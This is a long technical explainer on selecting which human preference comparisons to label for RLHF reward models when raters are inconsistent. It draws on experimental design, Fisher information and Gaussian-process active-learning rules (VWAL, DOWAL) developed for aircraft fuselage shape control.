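# Choosing Which Human Preference Comparisons to Collect When Raters Are Inconsistent

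## Preference comparisons, reward models and the selection problem

In a preference comparison, a person judges which of two outputs from an AI system is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to make these comparisons in bulk and use the results to adjust how a model behaves. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference data serves as a proxy because nobody can write an exact formula for a good reply that a computer could optimise, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Choosing is also easier than the alternatives, since someone who could not write an ideal reply, or would struggle to score one out of ten, can often still say which of two is better.

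Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The user prefers the second reply. The person who chooses between the replies is a rater, one choice by one rater is a label, and a comparison is called a "pair" for short.

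The number of possible pairs quickly exceeds what a developer can afford to label. One simulated test in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* by Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) uses 200 prompts with 16 outputs each, which gives 120 pairs per prompt and 24,000 in total. A developer with money for 2,000 labels could cover a twelfth of them. Outputs are cheap to generate, but labels are expensive, especially when they require an expert, as in medical assistance. Developers commonly avoid choosing among pairs by generating two outputs per prompt and labeling that one pair, or by generating a handful and labeling every pair. Han and colleagues propose generating many outputs and spending the same labeling budget on the pairs that will help most. Statisticians have studied similar problems for about a century in the field of experimental design, and much of their theory applies here.

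### From labels to a trained model

To learn from labels, a developer needs an assumption about how answers relate to quality. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose each output has a true score $r$, which nobody observes. The Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

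where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap. With a gap of 0 the answer is a coin toss. With a gap of 1, about 73% of labels agree with the true order; a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only differences count. Adding 5 to the score of every output for a prompt changes no probability, so the scores have no natural zero.

A reward model gives each output a score, and developers fit it so that preferred outputs score higher. They adjust the model to make the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$, summed over all labels, small. The loss on a label is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred output 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. In practice the reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number. If the rest of the network stays fixed,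 the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = \eta^\top \phi$, and the fitting reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' feature vectors. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, $\phi$ has 4,096 entries, which means many weights to estimate from a few thousand yes-or-no answers.

A single score also has to combine many factors. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, format, the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. Developers then tune the language model towards outputs with high scores, with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point. This tuning favours outputs that the reward model overrates as well as those that deserve their high scores, so an error in the reward model can do more damage after tuning than its size on the labelled pairs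 would suggest.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the tuning objective just described, reward minus a penalty of strength $\tau$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ that maximises it (a policy is the tuned model, seen as a set of probabilities over outputs) satisfies

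$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt $x$, so it cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's. The reward gap can then be written entirely in terms of probabilities that the language model already computes, and the developer can put it straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train on the labels. Suppose $\tau$ is 1, and the tuned model gives A twice the probability that the reference model gave it and B half. The implied gap is $\log 4$, about 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance that a rater prefers A. (Rafailov and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\tau$, but in work on raters, $\beta$ is rater consistency, a factor that multiplies the reward gap.) With either method, a label enters through the logistic function of a difference between two scores, and the theory of which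 labels are worth having is largely the same.

### How much one label can tell

One way to choose comparisons is to look for where predictions are least certain. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, makes this easy because it gives a prediction and a variance at every input. Suppose every output's score has variance 1 before any data is collected, and someone then measures one output's score exactly. For a second output whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, the predictive variance drops to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. For an output with a correlation of 0.1, it drops only to 0.99, so the next measurement should go there. A noisy measurement reduces the variance less. If its error has variance 1, the 0.19 becomes about 0.6.

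When choosing pairs, the relevant quantity is the variance of the difference between the two rewards, $\mathrm{Var}(r_A) + \mathrm{Var}(r_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_A, r_B)$, which appears in the slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. Two near-copies may each have a reward variance of 1, but if their covariance is 0.95, the variance of the difference is only 0.1, so they make a poor pair even though both rewards are uncertain.

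Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown parameter, and its inverse is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate. If the parameter is the reward gap of one pair, a label with probability $p$ of favouring A carries information $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a gap of 3, where the label is nearly certain. Estimating a gap near 0 with a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes at least 16 labels, while a gap near 3 takes about 89.

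A reward model has many weights, and its Fisher information is a matrix. Each label adds $p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two outputs' features, so a label is informative only about the direction in which the outputs differ. To compare two sets of pairs, one has to boil the matrix down to a number. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, set out the classical ways of doing it:

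- **D-optimality** maximises the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks the volume of the joint confidence region for all the weights.
- **A-optimality** minimises the average variance of the individual weights.
- **G-optimality** minimises the largest predictive variance anywhere in the pool.

A small example shows how they can disagree. Suppose a reward model has two weights, one for accuracy and one for length. Some pairs in the pool differ only by one unit of accuracy, the others differ only by two units of length, and all are near ties. Each accuracy pair then adds 0.25 to the information about the accuracy weight, and each length pair adds 1 to the information about the length weight. The budget covers 30 labels.

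| Accuracy pairs / length pairs | Determinant (D, higher is better) | Sum of the two variances (A, lower is better) | Largest variance of a predicted gap (G, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 / 15 | 56.25 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| 20 / 10 | 50.00 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

D- and G-optimality both favour the even split, while A-optimality assigns more labels to the weight that is harder to estimate. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D- and G-optimality have the same solutions for linear models, provided the design may assign any fraction of the budget to each candidate. A-optimality also depends on the units. Doubling the unit of length makes the A-optimal split even too, but leaves the D-optimal split unchanged. This makes D-optimality convenient for features from a neural network, whose scales are arbitrary.

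In the Bradley-Terry model, unlike a linear model with constant noise, the information depends on the unknown weights through $p$, so finding the best pairs requires the reward gaps that the labels are supposed to reveal. Huan and colleagues describe the usual solutions, which are to start from a best guess of the weights and revise it as data arrive, or to average the criterion over a range of plausible weights. The results of the first method can depend sharply on the guess.

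Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, raise a different objection, that D- and G-optimality depend on the width of the confidence interval around each gap but not on where the interval lies. Suppose the interval for one gap runs from 1 to 5, and for another from −0.2 to 0.3. The first is far wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so A is clearly the better output and more labels won't change that. A developer who only needs the order should collect labels for the second pair. A developer who needs accurate gap sizes, for example because the tuning step will trade one quality against another, has more reason to collect them for the first.

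### Uncertainty that labels remove, and randomness that stays

A prediction of 50% can reflect missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or randomness in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty). In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds on both, but study can settle only the vocabulary question, for example by checking a dictionary.

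Preference data contains both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and a reward model's prediction alone does not separate them. For example, a model may predict a 50% chance that A is preferred in each of two pairs. For the first pair, the labels so far are compatible with a true chance of either 90% or 10%, with equal weight on each. For the second, many earlier labels have established that the chance is 50%. The total uncertainty about the next answer, measured as entropy, is 1 bit in both cases. For the first pair, about 0.53 bits of this are epistemic, and a label will shift the model considerably. For the second, the whole bit is aleatoric. Because $p(1-p)$ is the same for both pairs, a rule based only on how close the prediction is to 50% cannot distinguish them.

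The division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clean than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that "reducible" only has a meaning relative to a fixed setting, because a new feature can make apparent randomness predictable. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives label noise as a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty and allows the same exception. This exception could matter for raters. A pair that splits them evenly may look like a coin toss until somebody records that one group likes short replies and another likes long ones. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers use them for. They show that the entropy split above only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove,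 and that this estimate can be badly wrong. The distinction is still useful for choosing pairs, as long as nobody treats the computed numbers as facts about the raters.

### The choices, and what counts as a saving

Developers collecting comparisons have to decide which pairs to ask about, who should rate them, whether to repeat a question, and when to stop. Liu and colleagues choose the pair and the rater jointly because raters differ in expertise and attention, so the same question can yield more from one person than from another. For a pair with a reward gap of 1, a single label matches the true order 73% of the time and a majority of three independent labels 82%, but the two extra labels could have gone to two new pairs. Ideally, collection stops when the model is good enough or when the next batch would improve it too little to justify the cost. Much of the theory assumes that answers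 arrive one at a time and that developers can use each one to choose the next question. Real collections often go out in large batches, which Han and colleagues attribute to the cost of coordinating raters, and developers then have to choose the pairs using only what they knew beforehand.

Whether this effort is worthwhile depends on how labelling cost is measured. The Stanford slides state that well-chosen comparisons "can save 80% of annotation cost", but the figure is hard to use because they give no task, quality level or baseline for it. For budgeting, labelling cost is the number of labels needed to reach a set quality. If random selection needs 10,000 labels to reach a given accuracy and a selection rule needs 6,000, the rule saves 40%. The count includes repeat labels and labels used to estimate how reliable the raters are. A gain in accuracy at a fixed budget is a different quantity,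 and the number of labels it corresponds to depends on how fast accuracy is still rising. Half a percentage point may correspond to a few dozen labels early on and to thousands once accuracy has almost stopped rising.

The quality measure also needs to be chosen in advance, because a selection rule can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Zhao and Jun require the correct order on every pair in the pool, with high probability, and count the labels needed to achieve it. Earlier work measured only how good the top-ranked output is, so a reward model could score well while confusing second and third place. Han and colleagues evaluate the tuned language model itself.

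The baseline is random selection, which means drawing pairs with equal probability from the same candidate pool that the selection rule uses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) does this and gives both methods the same labelling budget. The same-pool condition is easy to break. If a selection rule picks from sixteen outputs per prompt and the random baseline from two, the result mixes the benefit of choosing with the benefit of having more outputs to choose from. Some tests use a looser baseline. In one experiment with film reviews, Han and colleagues compare their design with the first 175 pairs on the list, which is a random draw only if the list is in random order.

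Two of the available selection rules come from manufacturing. In *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Considering Uncertainties with Application to Shape Control*, Yue, Wen and colleagues (2020) devised one rule based on predictive variance and another based on D-optimality, both for Gaussian processes whose inputs contain measurement error. They applied the rules to bending sections of aircraft fuselage into shape. Engineers can model the error from an actuator that pushes slightly harder than its setting, but a rater who prefers A in the morning and B in the afternoon is a different sort of problem. It is an open question whether rules designed for noisy measurements still reduce the number of labels needed when the noise comes from human inconsistency.

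## Two selection rules for Gaussian processes with uncertain inputs

Aircraft makers build composite fuselages in separate sections, whose shapes may not match where two of them meet. Experienced engineers correct this by trial and error, adjusting a section until its shape is close enough to the target. Yue and colleagues worked on an automatic system in which ten actuators along the edge of a section push and pull it while a laser system measures the result. The thesis *Stream of variation and shape control for composite fuselage assembly* reports a feasibility study in which ten actuators in a single plane could adjust a section's shape without damaging the fuselage.

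To compute the right forces, the system needs a model that predicts shape from force. Each training example requires loading a section and measuring it, which is slow and expensive, so Yue and colleagues wanted rules for choosing which forces to try next. A force setting here corresponds to a pair in preference data, and a measured shape corresponds to a label.

### The model, term by term

Let $F$ be the row of ten forces that the engineer sets, and $Y_j$ the deviation from the target shape at the $j$th critical point on the fuselage. The model adds up five terms:

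$$Y_j(F) = F S_j + F\tilde S_j + \tilde F S_j + z_j(F) + \varepsilon_j.$$

- $F S_j$ is the linear response. The ten numbers in $S_j$ are sensitivities: how far the point moves for each pound of force from each actuator.
- $F\tilde S_j$ is part variability. Real fuselages differ a little from the ideal one, so their sensitivities are off by $\tilde S_j$, which has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_S$. The effect grows with the force.
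- $\tilde F S_j$ is the input error. An actuator set to $F$ really delivers $F + \tilde F$, and engineers can take the covariance $\Sigma_F$ of the error from the actuator's stated tolerance.
- $z_j(F)$ is a Gaussian process with variance $\tau_j^2$, which covers whatever the linear terms miss. Its values at two similar settings are strongly correlated.
- $\varepsilon_j$ is measurement noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$.

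Yue and colleagues assume that the product $\tilde F \tilde S_j$, an actuator error acting on a part's deviation, is zero.

For choosing experiments, what counts is how these terms make measurements resemble each other. Two measurements at settings $F_a$ and $F_b$ have covariance

$$F_a \Sigma_S F_b^\top + \tau_j^2 R_z(F_a - F_b),$$

where $R_z$ is the correlation function of the Gaussian process. The variance of a single measurement has the same two terms plus $S_j^\top \Sigma_F S_j + \sigma_j^2$. Part variability appears in the covariance because the model uses one fuselage for all the measurements, and its peculiarities affect every one of them. The actuators err afresh at each setting, so their error adds to the variance of each measurement without linking it to the others. Repeated readings at one setting average out the measurement noise, but not the actuator error, which the model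 draws only once per setting.

The two selection rules also work with a simpler model, stochastic kriging (kriging is geostatisticians' name for Gaussian process prediction). Ankenman, Nelson and Staum introduced it in *Stochastic Kriging for Simulation Metamodeling* (2010) for computer simulations whose output varies from run to run. It keeps the trend, the Gaussian process and the noise, but drops the separate terms for parts and actuators, so their effects end up in the noise. Ordinary kriging fits a curve exactly through every observation, but *A tutorial on kriging-based stochastic simulation optimization* (2025) explains that the curve in stochastic kriging misses even the averages of repeated runs, because the model treats part of each observation as noise. In the tutorial, the noise variance can differ from point to point, whereas Yue and colleagues fix it at one value per output.

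The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have conflicting meanings in this literature. Ankenman and colleagues call noise in the output "intrinsic" and uncertainty about the response surface "extrinsic". Wang, Yue and colleagues (2020), in *Gaussian Processes with Input Location Error*, call noise in the inputs "intrinsic" and noise in the output "extrinsic".

### VWAL: the largest predictive variance

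The variance-based rule has the full name "variance-based weighted active learning", or VWAL. (Active learning is the machine-learning term for letting a model's current state determine which data to collect.) It runs as follows:

1. Measure the shape at a starting set of force settings, spread over the whole range.
2. Fit the model's parameters to the data by maximum likelihood.
3. For every candidate setting in a fixed pool, compute the predictive variance of each output.
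4. Multiply each variance by the weight $W_j$ of its output, add up the results, and select the candidate with the largest total.
5. Run that experiment, add the result to the data, and return to step 2.
6. Stop once the prediction error has stayed below the engineering tolerance for several steps, or after a preset number of steps.

Statisticians often use weights to discount noisy data, and it would be easy to read $W_j$ that way. Here the weights express how much each output matters. They sum to 1, and engineers set them from knowledge of the product, for example by giving more weight to the lower part of the fuselage. Suppose one candidate has predictive variances of 4 and 1 for two outputs, and another has 1 and 3. Equal weights give totals of 2.5 and 2, so VWAL picks the candidate with the variances 4 and 1. If the second output matters four times as much as the first, the totals become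 1.6 and 2.6 and the choice flips, although no noise level has changed. (The expanded version of the selection formula in the paper leaves out the weights, apparently by mistake.)

There is a more serious problem in the variance itself. Write $K_j$ for the covariance matrix of the measurements so far, and $r_j$ for their covariances with the response at a candidate $F_0$. Yue and colleagues give the predictive variance as

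$$\tau_j^2 - r_j^\top K_j^{-1} r_j,$$

the variance before any data minus the part that the data have removed. This is correct for stochastic kriging. In the full model, however, part variability also contributes to the variance before any data, so the formula should read

$$\tau_j^2 + F_0 \Sigma_S F_0^\top - r_j^\top K_j^{-1} r_j.$$

Without the middle term, the formula subtracts what the data showed about part variability from a total that leaves it out. The error is largest for candidates with large forces. In an example with a single actuator, let $\tau_j^2 = 1$ and $\Sigma_S = 1$, with a combined variance of 0.5 for actuator error and measurement noise, a correlation of $e^{-d^2}$ between settings a distance $d$ apart, and one measurement so far, at a force of 1. For a candidate with a force of 0, both formulas give 0.95. For a candidate with a force of 3, the corrected formula gives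 6.36 and the published one gives −2.64, which is impossible for a variance. VWAL would choose the force of 3 with the corrected formula and the force of 0 with the published one.

The slip may not have affected the results of the original tests. The sensitivities $S_j$ and the deviations $\tilde S_j$ multiply the same forces, so measurements on one fuselage can identify only their sum. Yue and colleagues estimate the size of the part variability by maximum likelihood, together with the other parameters. Because $S_j$ is free to fit the data, extra part variability never improves the fit and always lowers the likelihood, so its estimate is zero. The missing term is then also zero, and the full model reduces to stochastic kriging. An engineer who took $\Sigma_S$ from measurements of earlier fuselages would need the corrected formula.

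Both versions of the formula treat the sensitivities as known. In the case study, each output has ten sensitivities, and the first fit uses eleven measurements. That leaves one degree of freedom per output for estimating all the variances and the correlation length, so the early scores are based on very rough estimates.

### DOWAL: the most information about the covariance

The other rule, D-optimal weighted active learning (DOWAL), uses the same loop, but replaces steps 3 and 4. For each candidate it does the following:

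1. Add the candidate to the settings already measured.
2. For each output, compute the Fisher information matrix of the covariance parameters.
3. Invert the matrix, take the determinant, multiply it by $W_j$, and add up the results over the outputs.

DOWAL then selects the candidate with the smallest total. This choice is D-optimal because a small determinant of the inverse matrix means a large determinant of the original matrix.

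The covariance parameters are $\tau_j^2$, the correlation length, the noise variance and, in the full model, the size of the part variability. They describe how strongly and how smoothly the response varies. They do not include the sensitivities $S_j$ or the value of the response at any setting, so a model whose covariance parameters are estimated precisely could still predict badly in a region without data. In this respect, DOWAL differs from D-optimal design for regression weights, which is the version that suits a reward model.

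The main part of the information about parameters $a$ and $b$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(K_j^{-1}\frac{\partial K_j}{\partial a}K_j^{-1}\frac{\partial K_j}{\partial b}\right),$$

which depends on where the measurements are and not on what they show. It can therefore include a candidate before anyone has run it. Yue and colleagues add a term for how the estimated sensitivities shift when the covariance parameters change. That term contains the residuals, the differences between measured and fitted shapes. An untried candidate has no residual, and they do not explain what they put in its place.

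The two rules can favour quite different experiments. Suppose an engineer has made one measurement and wants to choose a second. The correlation between settings a distance $d$ apart is $e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$. The correlation length $\ell$ is the only unknown parameter, and its true value is 1. The Gaussian process has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1.

| Distance of the candidate from the first measurement | Predictive variance (VWAL, higher is better) | Information about the correlation length (DOWAL, higher is better) |
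|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

VWAL picks the most distant candidate, where the first measurement doesn't help predict the result. That candidate is almost useless for estimating the correlation length, because two results so far apart are nearly unrelated whether $\ell$ is a little above or a little below 1. At a distance of 0.1, the difference between the results is too small to distinguish from the noise. DOWAL chooses the candidate at 0.5.

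The weights in DOWAL also have less effect than they appear to, because an output with larger deviations can dominate the total whatever weight the engineer gives it. If the deviations at one point on the fuselage are twice as large as at another, its variance parameters are four times as large. With three such parameters, the determinant of the inverse information is $16^3$, or 4,096, times as large. In VWAL, the same doubling multiplies an output's contribution by 4. Rescaling the outputs to a common size beforehand, or summing the logarithms of the determinants, would avoid the problem.

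### What input error does to the choice

Yue and colleagues designed both rules to account for input error, but the error barely affects which candidate the rules select. It acts only through the linear response, so it adds $S_j^\top \Sigma_F S_j$ to the variance of every measurement, whatever the force setting. Suppose each of the ten actuators has a force error with a standard deviation of 5 pounds, and each pound moves a point by 0.0001 inches. The resulting error has a standard deviation of 0.0016 inches whether the actuators push at 10 pounds or at 450.

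A constant can still have an indirect effect, because it makes earlier measurements less informative. Suppose the Gaussian process has variance 1 everywhere. Candidate A has a correlation of 0.91 with one earlier measurement. Candidate B has a correlation of 0.88 with each of two others, which have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with A's neighbour. Without noise, the predictive variances are 0.17 for A and 0.18 for B, so VWAL picks B. If every measurement has a noise variance of 1, the predictive variances are 0.59 for A and 0.47 for B, so VWAL picks A. B's variance is lower because its two neighbours partly average out each other's noise. Such reversals require candidates with similar scores. They would also occur if the constant came from a poor laser instead of poor actuators, since the rules use only the sum of the two variances.

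Input error has a more interesting effect when the slope of the response varies. McHutchon and Rasmussen (2011), in *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise*, derived a general approximation by drawing a straight line through the fitted curve at each point. If the input has error covariance $\Sigma_x$ and the output has noise variance $\sigma_y^2$, the total noise variance of a measurement at $x$ is

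$$\sigma_y^2 + \nabla f(x)^\top\, \Sigma_x\, \nabla f(x),$$

where $\nabla f$ is the slope of the response. With a single input, this is the noise variance plus the squared slope times the input variance. A small slip in the input hardly changes the result where the curve is flat, and changes it a lot where the curve is steep. If the slope is the same everywhere, the formula gives a constant, and McHutchon and Rasmussen point out that their model is then essentially a standard Gaussian process. The fuselage model is this special case, with $S_j$ as the slope. Strictly, the Gaussian process $z_j$ has a slope too, and the model ignores actuator error there. This is reasonable as long as the fuselage bends nearly in proportion to the force.

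To test their approximation, McHutchon and Rasmussen fitted 60 points from a near-square wave, a curve with long flat stretches and sudden jumps, with an output noise of 0.05 and an input noise of 0.3 (both standard deviations). An ordinary Gaussian process estimated the output noise at 0.16 everywhere, because it had to account for the scatter at the jumps. Their method estimated 0.052 for the output and 0.305 for the input. The predicted curves were very similar, and the improvement was almost entirely in the error bars, which widened at the jumps and narrowed on the flat stretches. A rule that selects experiments by their variance depends on these error bars.

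When the noise varies, it also matters which variance a rule uses. Suppose two candidates have the same uncertainty about the true response, a variance of 1. The curve has a slope of 1 at the first and 5 at the second, and the input error and output noise each have a variance of 0.04. The noise variance of a measurement is then 0.08 at the first candidate and 1.04 at the second. Measuring would reduce the variance of the true response from 1 to 0.07 at the first, but only to 0.51 at the second. VWAL uses only the uncertainty about the response, so it would rank them equally. A rule that maximized the variance of the next measurement, including noise, would choose the second candidate, even though measuring there reduces the uncertainty less.

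### When extra noise is too simple a picture

Both the fuselage model and the slope formula treat input error as extra noise on each measurement. Cervone and Pillai (2015), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Location Errors*, show that an uncertain input also changes the covariance between measurements. For example, if the correlation at distance $d$ along a line is $e^{-d^2}$ and the input errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between two measurements at nearly the same recorded input falls from about 1 to 0.71. At a recorded distance of 2, it rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Extra noise can reproduce the fall but not the rise.

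Ignoring input error can be much worse. Without a noise term, the model requires two measurements at almost the same setting to agree almost perfectly. If input error makes them differ, the model can fit them only with an extremely steep slope, which can make predictions elsewhere badly wrong. Cervone and Pillai prove that, for a continuous covariance function, a single badly placed measurement can make the prediction error arbitrarily large. In one of their examples, the response at 5 is predicted from measurements at 0 to 4 and 6 to 10, with an input error of 0.2. Adding an eleventh measurement at some locations makes the prediction worse. If the model includes a noise term with variance 1, the harm is slight but does not vanish. A model used to collect data one point at a time should therefore at least include noise.

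Input error can even make a prediction more accurate. Suppose the only measurement is at a distance of 1 from the target, with the same correlation function as before. With an exact input, the mean squared error of the prediction is 0.86. If the input has an error with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the prediction accounts for it, the mean squared error falls to 0.82. The input error sometimes moves the measurement closer to the target, where it is more informative, and at this distance the gain outweighs the loss from the times it moves the measurement further away. Cervone and Pillai proved exactly when this happens for one measurement. Rahman and Taskin (2026), in *Gaussian Process Prediction under Gaussian Input Error*, extended the analysis to any number of measurements, with or without output noise. They found that the effect of a very small input error depends on the curvature of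 the covariance function at the distances involved. For the exponential covariance $e^{-d/\ell}$ in one dimension, a small enough input error always lowers the prediction error at a new point, provided no two measurements share a recorded input. They warn that this is not advice to add input error on purpose, since the result concerns particular targets and fixed model parameters. The effect cannot occur in the fuselage model, because input error only adds noise there.

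Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of stochastic kriging, the simpler model, with that of a predictor that makes the full adjustment to the covariance. They assumed that the new input has an error too, as it does when actuators carry out a planned adjustment. As measurements fill the input space, both methods approach the same prediction error, which stays above zero because the exact force the actuators will deliver is unknown. Yue and colleagues cite this result to support using either model. But the result describes the limit of many measurements, and a selection rule is meant to keep the number of measurements small. With few measurements and large input errors, Wang and colleagues found that the full adjustment predicted much better. In their fuselage study, the two methods performed about equally well over a range of small actuator errors, which better supports using the simpler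 model when errors are small.

Their formula for the limiting error can also be used to check the slope approximation. For a correlation of $e^{-d^2}$ and a process variance of 1, an input error of 0.1 contributes exactly 0.019, and the slope formula, averaged over the possible curves, gives 0.020. For an input error of 0.5, the exact value is 0.29 and the approximation gives 0.50. The approximation treats the curve as a straight line, so it is accurate only when the input errors are small compared with the distance over which the curve bends.

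### The fuselage test

Yue and colleagues tested their rules in simulation. They trained a Gaussian process on the output of a finite element model of the fuselage, a detailed physical simulation that earlier experiments on a real fuselage had helped to calibrate. They used this Gaussian process as the "oracle", the source of all the answers in the test, and added input errors. The test was very favourable to the rules because the oracle came from the same family of models as the one being fitted.

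Each run started from 11 settings, because earlier work had shown that reasonable predictions need at least 10. They formed a Latin hypercube, which divides the range of each force into as many slices as there are settings and uses every slice once. The candidate pool was another Latin hypercube, with 200 settings between −450 and 450 pounds. VWAL and DOWAL competed with four baselines:

- a fresh design for each sample size, without active learning
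- random selection from the pool
- selection of the candidate furthest from all earlier settings
- expected improvement, a rule for finding the highest or lowest point of a function

Expected improvement is an odd opponent here, because it spends its experiments looking for an optimum, while the test rewards accurate predictions everywhere.

With more than 17 samples, VWAL had the smallest mean absolute deviation from the oracle at 200 evaluation settings, both averaged over the outputs and for the worst output. DOWAL did not stand out on either measure, but it had the lowest mean squared error in leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each sample from the rest. Random selection, distance-based selection and expected improvement also performed well. Yue and colleagues attribute this mainly to the pool, whose settings were already spread evenly over the range, so even a random draw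 covered it fairly well.

DOWAL may have won in cross-validation partly because its test was easier. The formula for the cross-validation score averages over the evaluation settings, but the written procedure leaves out each of the samples collected so far. If the experiments followed the written procedure, each rule was tested on the samples it had chosen. VWAL chooses settings far from the others, and these are hard to predict when left out. A rule that places samples closer together gets an easier test, without necessarily producing a better model of the fuselage.

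Yue and colleagues also show only one learning curve per method and mention neither repeated runs nor error bars, so readers can't tell how much the results vary by chance. Random selection in particular can do well or badly depending on the draw, and one curve isn't enough to tell which happened. Their curves suggest that luck matters. Errors rose for some methods between samples 26 and 28, and VWAL's cross-validation score got worse because of sample 27 alone, which they suspect lay off the typical response surface. If one measurement can change a score this way, a narrow lead in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better.

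The test also does not show a saving in the number of samples needed for the same accuracy. Yue and colleagues report that 20 samples are enough for a mean deviation below 0.007 inches, but they do not report how many samples random selection needed to reach that accuracy.

Active learning did worse in a later test on a similar system. *Partitioned Active Learning for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) describes predicting the stress left in a fuselage after ten actuators reshape it, which is harder than predicting the shape. Each active method started from 20 samples and chose 20 more from a pool of 1,000. All but one did worse than two passive designs, which choose samples without using earlier results.

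## How an inconsistent rater differs from an error in the inputs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters' answers vary most on near-ties, and labels on these pairs give the most information about the reward gap. Engineers, by contrast, learn less from a noisy instrument than from a precise one, so they have reason to avoid the experiments whose results vary most. Following the same advice for preference comparisons would rule out near-ties. But raters can be inconsistent for other reasons too, and most of these do make labels less useful.

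### Why the most random answers can be the most informative

For a measurement with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, and also for a yes-or-no answer, the Fisher information about an unknown quantity is

$$I = \frac{(\text{slope})^2}{\text{variance}},$$

where the slope is the change in the expected result per unit of the quantity, and the variance is that of a single result.

A laser's expected reading moves one for one with the true position, so its slope is 1 and each reading carries information equal to one over the noise variance. That information is 20 for a laser with a variance of 0.05 and 4 for one with a variance of 0.25, so an engineer needs five readings from the noisier laser to learn as much as from one reading of the other.

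Now count a label as 1 if the rater prefers output A and 0 if the rater prefers B. Its expected value is $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The slope of the logistic function is also $p(1-p)$, so

$$I(\Delta) = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p).$$

The information a label carries about the gap equals the label's variance. A label with a variance of 0.25 (a tie) therefore carries five times as much information as one with a variance of 0.05 (a gap of about 2.9). The ratio was reversed for the two lasers, where the lower-variance reading carried more information.

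This happens because the curve relating the gap to the share of raters who prefer A flattens as the gap grows. If the gap grows from 4 to 5, the share rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, so the two gaps are hard to distinguish even with a large batch of labels. If it grows from 0 to 1, the share rises from 50% to 73%. The engineer's rule still holds for the probability $p$ itself, since a label carries information $1/[p(1-p)]$ about it. A developer who only wanted to know how often raters prefer A would get the most precise estimate per label from lopsided pairs.

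Near-copies are still a poor choice, because how much a label reveals about a reward model's weights also depends on how far apart the two outputs' features are. If two pairs are both ties, but the feature differences in one are a tenth as large, its labels carry a hundredth of the information. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing comparisons for reward models, describes one factor in the information as encouraging exploration of the feature space and the other as discouraging trivial comparisons.

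### Where the two problems coincide

Psychologists had a model of inconsistent judgement long before anyone trained a reward model. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that one person who compares the same two handwriting samples on two occasions may give different answers. He supposed that the perceived quality of a sample fluctuates around a typical value $S$. The fluctuations follow a normal distribution, and he named their standard deviation $s$ the "discriminal dispersion". On each occasion the person picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. The chance of picking A over B is then

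$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_A - S_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. Statisticians call this S-shaped curve a probit curve. Thurstone noted that someone in a generous mood overrates both samples, which raises $\rho$, and the shared part of the error cancels. With dispersions of 1 and typical values 1 apart, the better sample wins 76% of the time if $\rho$ is 0 and 84% if $\rho$ is 0.5.

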